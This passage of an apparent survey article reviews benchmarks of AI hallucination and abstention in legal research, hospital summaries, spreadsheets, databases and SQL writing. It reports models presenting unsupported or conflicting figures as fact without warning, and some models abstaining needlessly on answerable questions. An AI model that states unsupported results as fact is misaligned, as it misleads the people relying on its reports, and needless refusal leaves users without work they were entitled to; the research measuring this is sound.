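The two commercial tools made opposite errors, with Westlaw reporting laws that don't exist and Lexis+ AI omitting real ones. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama law allows this, and Alaska has no such law. Westlaw listed both states and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code. Lexis+ AI listed neither, which was right for Alaska but wrong for Alabama.

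Neither score is good for a yes-or-no test. The error counts imply that the right answer was "no" for roughly 60% of the questions, so a program that always said "no" would have done about as well as either product. However, the paper gives a score of 50% for always saying "yes", which implies an even split. Westlaw was at a disadvantage because its tool accepts only 300 characters per question, which forced Afane and colleagues to cut most of the background they gave the other systems.

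STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had built, treats a legal code as structured data. It records the section each provision belongs to and attaches the definitions and cross-references the provision depends on. A language model then judges every provision that passes a keyword filter. STARA's advantage over standard RAG could come from the added context, the wider search or both.

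Many of STARA's apparent errors were gaps in the government lawyers' list. For instance, the lawyers had missed programmes or laws in five states that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not recheck the commercial tools' errors, so the fair comparison with those tools uses STARA's uncorrected 83%.

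The testing company Vals AI found much higher scores on ordinary legal research. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal tools got 79% to 81% of 210 questions right, compared with 80% for ChatGPT and 71% for lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT was using web search, which is a form of retrieval, so its score doesn't show that retrieval is unnecessary. The specialised databases helped more with the quality of sources, where the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

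Retrieval also seems to help when people use the tools for real work. The LLRX review describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The two tools differed in more than retrieval, so the trial does not isolate its effect.

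Errors still reach the courts. In April 2026 a US appeals court criticised a lawyer whose staff had prepared a brief with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes another case from October, in which a person who wrote court filings admitted using legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That total is weak evidence about legal research tools, because most of the reported incidents have come from general chatbots.

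### Summaries of hospital records

A summary of a patient's record is harder for a doctor to check than a cited case is for a lawyer, who can open the case, because nothing in the summary shows what it left out. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system of a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes their main results.

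The tool wrote 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters. To check them, Bodanki and colleagues built an AI detector that split each summary into small factual statements and flagged suspected hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on five more. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements, or about seven of the roughly 60 statements in an average summary.

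The detector flags 12% of statements, but its own errors make that rate uncertain. It agreed with the physicians on 286 of 295 statements (96.95%), an error rate of about 3%. The true hallucination rate could therefore be as low as about 9%, if all the errors were false alarms, or as high as about 15%, if they were all missed hallucinations. The comparison with physicians also covered only five summaries, which is a small sample. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but the overall rate doesn't distinguish an invented symptom from a real one with the wrong date.

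The 12% also can't be compared with the legal tools' 17% or 33%, because Bodanki and colleagues counted individual statements, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers and failed any that contained a false statement. Most of the hospital summaries might fail by that stricter standard.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Clinical notes can repeat one another, so it may have missed less than 94% of the useful information. But the hallucination rate doesn't measure omissions, so a summary that leaves out a serious allergy can score perfectly if everything it includes is true. Omissions can also make a summary false. If an early note suspects pneumonia and a later one rules it out, a tool that uses only the first may report pneumonia. That statement would match every note the tool had used, much as a legal tool can correctly quote a case that has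 been overruled.

An earlier Epic tool left out some notes. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the version at UC San Diego Health read only discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians, so nurses' notes never reached the model. The notes and the summary together also had to fit within 8,192 tokens, or about nine pages of an annual report.

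Epic IP Insights was also inconsistent. When it generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Unless the records changed in between, what a doctor read about a patient depended partly on chance. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Doctors have had better results when they edit the AI-written text. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which physicians used AI-written text in 57% of their final notes. Their main remaining concern was omitted details.

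These hospital figures do not show how much retrieval reduces hallucination. A model cannot summarise notes it has not seen, so the useful test would compare summaries made from selected notes with summaries made from the whole record. An exam allows a simpler experiment, because a model can attempt it with and without documents.

### When retrieved text lowers a score

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2025) tests language models on the 2022 qualifying exam for urban planners in China. The exam covers three subjects, with 100 questions each. In each subject, 80 questions have one right option out of four. The other 20 have two to four right options out of five, and the model must choose exactly the right set. Random guessing would get 25% of the first kind right and 4% of the second.

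Zheng and colleagues tested retrieval using GPT-4o-mini and a collection of textbooks and past exam papers. The program searched either the raw text or a version they had converted into questions and answers. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step without any documents.

| Condition | Principles: one answer | Principles: several | Professional knowledge: one answer | Professional knowledge: several | Regulations: one answer | Regulations: several |
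|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 42.5% | 15.0% |
| Raw text | 52.5% | 5.0% | 68.8% | 45.0% | 53.8% | 5.0% |
| Questions and answers | 58.8% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 56.3% | 20.0% |
| No documents, step-by-step reasoning | 53.8% | 10.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

Retrieval generally improved scores, raising every score on single-answer questions by 11 to 25 percentage points. The exception was multiple-answer questions on regulations, where raw text cut the score from 15% to 5%.

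That drop is from three right answers to one, out of twenty, and the same model got two right in a separate run without documents, so chance could account for much of the difference. The published results are also inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues give an overall regulations score of 48% with raw text, but their separate scores for the two kinds of question imply 44%. The overall score would be 48% if the model had got five multiple-answer questions right instead of one, which would be an improvement. Their discussion describes a drop, so the error may be in the overall score.

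Even if this drop is due to chance, a true passage can cause a wrong answer. Suppose a question asks which of five kinds of building work need a permit, and the right answer is four of them. If the search finds a passage that mentions two, the model may choose just those two, although without the passage it might have considered each option separately. Regulations add another risk because a general rule often has exceptions elsewhere in the text, so a passage that gives only the rule can look like a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues describe the same danger in law, where a rule may sound relevant but not apply because the case doesn't meet some special condition.

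Converting the text into questions and answers may reduce this risk, since each entry includes the question it answers. The model got four of the twenty regulations questions right with that version. But the raw text worked better on multiple-answer questions about professional knowledge (45% versus 30%), so neither format was consistently safer.

Step-by-step reasoning without documents did about as well as retrieval overall, and better on the regulations questions with several answers. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have already encoded much of the material but failed to use it when it answered directly. Kim and colleagues found that most papers had overlooked this possibility when they concluded that a model needed outside knowledge. Zheng and colleagues report no run that combined reasoning with retrieval, so their results don't show how much the documents would add to step-by-step reasoning.

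## Databases with missing or contradictory data: answering when no answer exists

Most of the questions so far had an answer that a model could look up or calculate, including those GPT-6 Luna answered almost perfectly with map tools. Real spreadsheets and databases often have missing columns, blank cells or contradictory entries. The model should then abstain, but most benchmarks don't reward abstention.

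### Spreadsheets that no longer contain the answer

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged spreadsheets to test whether models would abstain from answering questions about them. They started with answerable questions from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA (mostly Excel workbooks) and DABench (almost all CSV files). One AI model chose a suitable alteration, another edited the files, and a third checked that they no longer supported a single answer. Ten experts then voted on the results, which produced 1,205 unanswerable questions. Eight models tried to answer them in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run code on the files.

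One workbook is a quality ledger for kitchen range hoods, and the question asks how many hoods were launched. The original 40 records add up to 1,151. The altered ledger has one more record, which repeats an existing one except for the quantity:

| Record | Model | Barcode range | Quantity launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A-Model-1 | A27N…33 | 43 |
| Added | A-Model-1 | A27N…33 | 25 |
| 39 others | Various | Various | 1,108 in total |

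The total is 1,151 if the first quantity is right and 1,133 if the second is. Claude Sonnet 5 summed the whole column, including both quantities, and answered 1,176. It should have pointed out that the two records conflict and asked which was correct.

A grading model scores each response. A full refusal scores 1. It declines to answer or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and states no result. A partial refusal scores 0.5. For the ledger, that could be a response that mentions the clash but still offers 1,151. Anything else scores 0, including a refusal for the wrong reason. The refusal score is the average:

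refusal score = (full refusals + 0.5 × partial refusals) / questions

On AIDABench-QA, GPT-5.5 fully refused 12.99% of questions and partially refused 20.46%. Partial refusals count half, so it scored 23.22%. It scored 25.19% on DABench, and its average of 24.21% was the highest of any model. The last column below comes from a second test, in which the altered files still contained the answer.

| Model | Full refusals | Refusal score | Right answers lost after harmless changes |
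|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5% | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5% | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2% | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Some responses scored 0 because the model ran out of steps or returned nothing usable, not because it hallucinated. On AIDABench-QA, 74.8% of the zero-scoring responses, or roughly three in five of all attempts, gave an unsupported answer with no warning.

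In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors found the same behavior in a more realistic setting when they compared AI agents' working papers with those of human auditors. One procedure covered events after the end of the financial year, but the files contained no data for that period. Agents documented the current year's transactions instead of noting that they could not carry out the procedure.

### Why contradictions are harder to notice than gaps

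Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when the data contradicted itself. The breakdown of failures that Shi and colleagues give for AIDABench-QA implies these rates for each type of alteration:

| Alteration | Questions | Attempts with no valid refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A required file is gone | 32 | 65% |
| A required column is gone, or never existed | 175 | 72% |
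| Required values are blank | 109 | 78% |
| Data for a later step is gone | 60 | 79% |
| Labels that give values their context are gone | 16 | 95% |
| Two different columns have the same heading | 92 | 98% |
| Two records contradict each other | 78 | 99% |

A likely reason is that missing data is more likely than contradictory data to interrupt a program. Code that refers to a missing column stops with an error, but if a ledger has two quantities for the same hoods, the code adds them up and returns a number. The fifth row of the table supports this explanation. In one of those cases, a workbook had a separate sheet of staff records for each month, and the alteration merged them into one sheet with no month column. Every value was still there, so code could run. GPT-5.5 grouped the staff by the month they were hired, which answers a different question.

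Software can also hide a contradiction. In another workbook, two columns of staff scores both had the heading "Total Score". Pandas, the Python library that GPT-5.5 used, automatically renamed the second one "Total Score.1". GPT-5.5 found that the columns differed in 399 rows, but it chose the one without the suffix because that was the column "explicitly named" Total Score, and reported its average as fact.

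GPT-5.5 had noticed this problem, and other models also noticed gaps and filled them. When the total score column was missing from the same workbook, a Gemini 3 model averaged four partial scores, reasoning that they used the same scale. It reported that 16.16% of staff were high performers. The real column gives either 58.48% or 69.79%, depending on which of the two "Total Score" columns was the original. In a third case, Qwen3.6 27B had to count the people who appeared in two files, found that one file was missing, and answered "0".

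Shi and colleagues conclude that models go ahead with any calculation that runs, without checking whether the data still supports it. They argue that a model should check the evidence at each stage of an analysis, because making the final sentence more cautious would be too late.

### How reliable the refusal scores are

Shi and colleagues don't publish the prompt they gave the tested models, so it is unclear whether the models were told they could refuse. They report, without giving figures, that warning models about possible alterations raised refusal scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but that the scores stayed low. Some of the failures may therefore have come from treating the question as a request for a number even when the data didn't support one.

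The paper also doesn't name the grading model or report how often it agreed with human graders. The grading was fairly simple, because the model received the correct reason for refusing along with each response. Distinguishing a partial refusal from no refusal takes judgment, but this doesn't affect the main result. GPT-5.5 would still score only 32% if every partial refusal counted as a full one.

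Some questions are less clearly unanswerable than the one about the ledger. One was to find the average transaction amount "for records with transaction data", after the alteration had blanked one supplier's amount. A Gemini 3 model averaged the other 20, which is arguably what was requested. In another case, a staff survey had two columns headed "Your Age", one of which held years since joining. Qwen3.7-Max chose the column with actual ages but scored 0 because the headings gave no basis for the choice.

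GPT-5.4 automatically checked which altered questions were unanswerable. This may have favoured GPT-5.5 if the two models tend to recognise the same problems.

### When the answer is still there

To catch models that refuse too often, Shi and colleagues also made 1,135 altered versions of questions whose answers stayed the same. Some changes only rearrange the data or express it differently, for instance by shuffling rows, converting kilograms to grams or splitting one table into several. Others add distractions, such as a column with a similar name. The score counts only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. Claude Sonnet 5 did best but still lost 9.10% of its correct answers.

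Adding rows that are not real observations was the most damaging change for every model. For example, if the table of four companies gains a row marked "Total", with 2,254 for 2024, a program that sums the column returns 4,508, twice the real figure. Moving data between worksheets was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models.

Shuffling rows or columns had comparatively little effect. Code that selects a column by name works wherever the column is. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, where the models had to read the table themselves, the order of the table's text greatly affected accuracy.

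Some of the losses may be due to chance, because a model can also fail an unchanged question on a second attempt. However, the most disruptive group of changes caused failures 2.8 times as often as the mildest, so chance can't explain all the losses. A needless refusal would also count as a lost answer, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many there were, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5's greater caution contributed to its 13.23% loss.

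### Checking claims against databases too large to read

Establishing that information is missing is harder in a database with millions of records. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models claims to check against 80 real databases, which averaged 11.6 tables and 4.6 million records. The models could not read that much data, so they had to write SQL queries, with up to 20 tool calls per claim. The prompt offered three verdicts (supported, contradicted and "not enough info") and gave an example of each.

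GPT-5 wrote the claims from existing questions with known answers. For a question about which five Californian cities had the lowest school enrolment, a supported claim listed the right five and a contradicted claim listed other cities. A third claim, that most families in one of the five choose homeschooling, can't be checked because the database has no data on homeschooling. The main test had about 1,000 claims, split equally among the three verdicts, so random guessing would score about 33%.

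No model exceeded 83%, and 17 of the 30 scored below 55%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Uncheckable claims correctly left undecided | Checkable claims wrongly left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67.3% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 86.2% | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 66.7% | 74.7% | 24% |
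| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 10.7% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.6% | 95.2% | 79% |

The last column is an estimate based on how often each model's "not enough info" verdicts were correct. It shows why a high abstention rate can be misleading. Qwen3-8B left 94% of the uncheckable claims undecided, but it also withheld a verdict on more than half of the checkable ones. A model that can't write a working query may answer "not enough info" even when the information is there. The three most accurate models almost never withheld a verdict wrongly, but they gave an unsupported one on 22% to 33% of the uncheckable claims.

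Theologitis and colleagues describe this as a difference between proprietary models, which abstain too little, and open models, which abstain too much. OpenAI's older small models don't fit that description well. GPT-4.1 nano abstained on most checkable claims, while GPT-4o mini hardly ever abstained.

Besides giving unsupported verdicts on uncheckable claims, models misjudged claims that could be checked. GPT-5 mini recognised 95% of the false claims but only 75% of the true ones, and about three quarters of its errors were claims it wrongly called contradicted. Faulty queries could explain many of these errors, since a true claim looks false when a query returns a slightly different figure. Some models also gave a verdict without querying the database, although the prompt told them to look at its structure first. The best models typically made four to eight tool calls per claim, and accuracy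 was lower with fewer or more.

Only a third of the uncheckable claims in the test were about data missing from the database. Another third were opinions, such as which city has the most nurturing schools, and the rest were about hypothetical events. Theologitis and colleagues don't report separate results for the three kinds, so we can't tell from the scores how well models recognise missing data. The proprietary models were all small or inexpensive versions, and larger ones might do better. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because a model from the same family wrote the claims.

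### Retrieved text that lacks the answer

A model that uses retrieval has to make a similar decision when the search returns a relevant page without the answer. This is common. In tests by Strich and colleagues, the better of two search methods missed the right page of a financial report about half the time.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond in this situation. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Birch's 2022 accounts would be sufficient for a question about Birch's revenue that year, but Alder's would not. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it before a model responds. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

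Those 115 cases also show how models responded to each kind of text. The questions concerned general knowledge and the models date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
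| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the text was insufficient, all four models abstained on at least half of the questions, but three gave wrong answers to more than a third. The groups are small, so each question changes a score by about two percentage points.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they had retrieved text than when they had none. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is desirable, because many of the abstentions became right answers, but it is harmful when abstentions become wrong answers. Two members of the research team, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), report in their summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, that Gemma gave wrong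 answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the search failed, and those may be harder.

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident. If so, retrieval can cause a model to produce an extrinsic hallucination where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", even when every retrieved sentence is true.

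Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would prevent some errors but also block correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with text that Gemini had labelled insufficient. Sometimes the answer came from the model's training or from a lucky guess between two options. In other cases, the text contained one fact and the model's training supplied the rest.

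### Improving abstention, and what it costs

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A small statistical model uses both to predict hallucinations, and the system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of right answers among the questions they answered by up to 2–10%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set about Wikipedia, adding the label raised its accuracy on those questions by more than five percentage points over using confidence alone. It would have got some of the unanswered 30% right. The label gave no improvement for Gemma on Musique, a harder set.

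Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to say "I don't know", but the training backfired. They used 2,000 examples from Musique. In 400 of these, the text was insufficient to answer the question, so they replaced the answer with "I don't know".

| Mistral 7B with retrieval, on Musique | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on ordinary answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
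| Trained with "I don't know" for insufficient text | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training with "I don't know" examples raised abstention by 2.2 points compared with ordinary training, but cut right answers by 8.4 points. The model still abstained less than it had before any training. One possible reason is that Joren and colleagues kept whichever version of each trained model gave the most right answers, which may have favoured versions that rarely abstained.

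Other training methods have worked better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to teach a three-billion-parameter model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model also became better at refusing on two benchmarks that were not used in training. Larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at abstaining, so abstaining seems to require specific training.

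*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models go on to answer an unsolvable one. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such signals to decide whether to answer questions about a database. Its detector reads the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B after the model has processed the question and the database's structure. If the estimated chance that the question is answerable is too low, the system refuses before the model writes any SQL.

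The detector averaged an F1 of 88.5% with Llama and 88.8% with Qwen across four benchmarks, about four to six points above the best alternative. Ren and colleagues trained a separate detector for each benchmark, so these scores don't show how well one would work on an unfamiliar database. F1 also doesn't show how many answerable questions the detector blocks. Operators can set the threshold to limit needless refusals, but a lower threshold lets more unanswerable questions through.

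Searching again can avoid some refusals. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks whether the retrieved text covers every part of a question. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies, and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches for "rashes". It answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly while choosing between four document collections. Google reports no abstention rate, so this result doesn't show what the system does when a record doesn't exist.

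## Writing database queries: how accurate the judge in a tree search must be

When a model answers from a database too large to read, its answer depends on the query it writes. Faulty queries probably caused many of the wrong verdicts in the claim-checking tests by Theologitis and colleagues. One possible remedy is to have the model write several queries, or several versions of each part, and let a judge choose among them. Chen, White and colleagues tested this idea early on in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) and found that results depended heavily on the judge.

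They had CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, answer 400 questions from a public set called Spider and 300 from a harder one called BIRD. It also wrote short Python programs to solve 500 school mathematics problems. A judge scored the output, and three methods used the scores:

- In re-ranking, the model writes five complete queries and the program returns the one with the highest score.
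- In repeated correction, the model revises its best query for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve three times in a row.
- In tree search, the model builds the query one clause at a time and can return to an earlier branch.

### One query, clause by clause

One of their examples uses a database of concerts and asks which countries the singers above age 20 come from. The right query is:

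```
SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer WHERE age > 20;
```

The tree search might reach it as follows, with invented branches and scores:

1. The model proposes two openings, `SELECT DISTINCT country` and `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT country)`. It extends each opening into several complete queries, because the judge scores only complete ones. Each opening takes the score of its best completion, here 0.8 for the list of countries and 0.6 for the count.
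2. The search continues from the list. The model proposes `FROM singer`, which scores 0.9, and a version that joins the singers to a table of concert performances, which scores 0.7.
3. The model adds `WHERE age > 20`, which scores 0.95, or `WHERE age >= 20`, which scores 0.6. The first version is complete and has the highest score, so the search returns it.

The program keeps all partial queries in one list and always extends the one with the highest score. If both versions in the second step had scored below 0.6, it would have gone back to the count. Unlike the usual form of MCTS, this one gives no bonus to rarely visited branches.

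### Queries that run but answer a different question

All the rejected branches in this example would also run without error. The count returns "3" instead of three countries. The join leaves out singers who have never performed at a listed concert, and `>=` includes the 20-year-olds. Database software checks that a query is grammatical and that its tables and columns exist, but it can't check whether the query answers the user's question, which it never receives.

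Some of these errors come from misreading the database. *SQLens* (2025) describes a query on bank data that matches client numbers to account numbers. Both columns contain numbers, so the software would pair client 17 with account 17, whoever owns the account. In an example from *SQLConductor* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a query looked for "Portuguese (Brasil)" when the database had "Portuguese (Brazil)". Such a condition matches no rows, and a model could wrongly report that no such records exist.

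Other errors come from misreading the question. *ACTS-SQL* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for the three products in each category with the highest monthly sales in 2022. The model ranked products by their sales for the whole year. Several rounds of correction changed the grouping and date filters but kept the yearly total.

A wrong query can also return the right result by luck. If no singer in the database is exactly 20, `age > 20` and `age >= 20` return the same list. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured an average false positive rate of 32.8% when a program graded queries by comparing their results with those of the correct query. Most benchmarks for database queries grade this way, so their accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

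### A simulated judge with adjustable accuracy

To find out how accurate a judge has to be, Chen and colleagues built one whose accuracy they could set. It compares the first five rows of a query's result with those of the correct query and computes the overlap between their cells as an F1 score, s. It then draws a random number p between 0 and 1:

score = s if p < τ, or 1 − s otherwise

With τ at 0.9, a query with an overlap of 0.43 scores 0.43 nine times out of ten and 0.57 otherwise. A correct query scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The judge therefore ranks the correct query above a partly wrong one with probability τ. Its accuracy is lower if a wrong query matches the first five rows.

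On the database questions, the judge's accuracy (τ) had to be about 0.8 before all three methods beat having the model write one query. At 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to outperform them. Repeated correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10–20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because the model had to complete many partial queries.

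Tree search needs such an accurate judge partly because errors compound over a series of choices. Suppose a query requires five choices in a row and the search can't go back. If the judge makes each choice correctly 80% of the time, it gets all five right 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% accuracy per choice, this rises to 59% (0.9⁵).

Backtracking improves these odds because the search can replace a wrong choice. Suppose the judge checks each choice once more, with the same accuracy, and the search replaces any choice that fails. At 80% accuracy, a choice is right and passes the check with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that a choice fails the check, whether it is right or wrong, is 0.32, and its replacement is right 80% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896, and all five succeed with a probability of 58%. At 90% accuracy,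 the probability that all five succeed is 87%.

This assumes that the judge's second error is independent of its first. A real judge that overlooks a bad join once will probably overlook it again, in which case backtracking helps much less.

Scoring a branch by its best completion makes the search even more fragile, because one inflated score can stop the search from discarding a bad branch. If a wrong clause has five worthless completions, the simulated judge gives at least one of them full marks 67% of the time when τ is 0.8 and 41% when τ is 0.9.

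### The judges of 2024

Chen and colleagues used a language model as a real judge, asking it whether a query was correct and taking the probability of "Yes" as the query's score. They paired right queries with wrong ones and measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the right query scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo, the best judge they tested, reached 76.5% on Spider, 76.2% on BIRD and 93.8% on the mathematics problems. It was too expensive to use in the full experiments, so they never ran a tree search with it.

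As a judge, CodeLlama-13B scored 49.4% on BIRD, no better than guessing. In half of a sample of 50 mistakes, it had given the higher score to a query that didn't run. Chen and colleagues therefore gave every query that failed to run a score of zero, and showed the judge the first five rows of the result.

| Judge | Questions | Query only | Zero for queries that fail | Result shown as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
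| CodeLlama-13B | Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | BIRD | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a judge | Spider | 69.7% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a judge | BIRD | 62.1% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Spider | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | BIRD | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The largest gain was 30.2 percentage points, for CodeLlama-13B on BIRD. Almost all of it (29.4 points) came from rejecting queries that failed to run, which the database software can do without a language model. Showing the judge the query's result added only 0.8 points in that case, and at most 5.2 points in the other rows.

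The better judges made all three methods more accurate but did not put tree search ahead:

| Judge | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: correction | Spider: tree search | BIRD: re-ranking | BIRD: correction | BIRD: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, query only | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, both changes | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
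| Trained CodeLlama-13B, both changes | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Simulated, τ = 1 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |

Without a judge, a single query was right 62.3% of the time on Spider and 16.0% on BIRD. With real judges, neither correction nor tree search had a statistically significant improvement over re-ranking. On BIRD, re-ranking took 16 to 24 seconds per question, correction took 41 to 85, and tree search took 263 to 405.

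GPT-3.5-Turbo with both changes reached about 90% accuracy, the level at which tree search began to do better in the simulation, but using it as the judge still did not improve tree search. One likely reason is that the simulated judge makes errors at random, whereas a real judge tends to repeat the same kind of error. Another possible reason is that Chen and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of queries, but a search keeps producing new ones.

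Re-ranking got 28 Spider questions right that tree search got wrong with the trained judge. In 17 of these, the judge scored a wrong query above a right one, and in the other 11, the search ended before it found a right query. With repeated correction, there were 15 cases in which the model wrote the correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

Even a perfect judge can give several branches the same score, which leaves tree search no basis for choosing between them. With the perfect judge, correction succeeded on 25 BIRD questions where tree search failed. On 12 of these, tree search picked the wrong branch from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur early in the search, when no completion overlaps with the right answer and every branch scores zero.

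### Agreement as a judge

CodeLlama-13B and GPT-4-Turbo are now far behind the best models, and later systems have also tried other kinds of judge. *Alpha-SQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS to arrange steps such as choosing tables, looking up values, writing the query and revising it. To score a query, the program has the model write five more from the same point, runs them all, and calculates the fraction of the five that give the same result as the original, without asking a model whether the query is correct. After 24 passes through the tree, it returns the query whose result has the most agreement.

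With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alpha-SQL answered 69.7% of the 1,534 BIRD development questions correctly. On a sample of 147 questions, it raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 47.6% to 64.6%. This 17-point gain includes the effect of tools, because Alpha-SQL also searches the database for values that match the question and uses execution results to revise queries. The main experiments don't compare tree search with a simple vote among the same number of separately written queries, so they don't show how much the tree contributed.

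Agreement is a sensible judge when a model's errors vary, since five faulty queries will rarely give the same wrong result. It fails when the model misreads the question the same way every time. If every query wrongly ranks products by yearly sales, the results all match and the score is 1. *IESR* (2026), a later tree search for database queries, uses the same kind of score and has the same weakness.

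A fixed sequence of steps can reach similar accuracy without a tree search. In tests by Zhu, Peng and colleagues, DeepEye-SQL used such a sequence with the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 70.6%. It finished the BIRD questions in 4.9 hours, compared with 29.1 hours for Alpha-SQL. The accuracy gap of less than one point is weak evidence that either system is more accurate, because an audit that Zhu, Choi and colleagues cite found errors in 52% of the entries in this question set.

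### Backtracking with stronger models

Better evidence for backtracking comes from the repair of faulty queries. ACTS-SQL, the system by Huang and colleagues, lists possible readings of an ambiguous request as branches, writes a query for one, and goes back to try another if the model judges the result wrong. It can also run test queries and inspect the values in a column.

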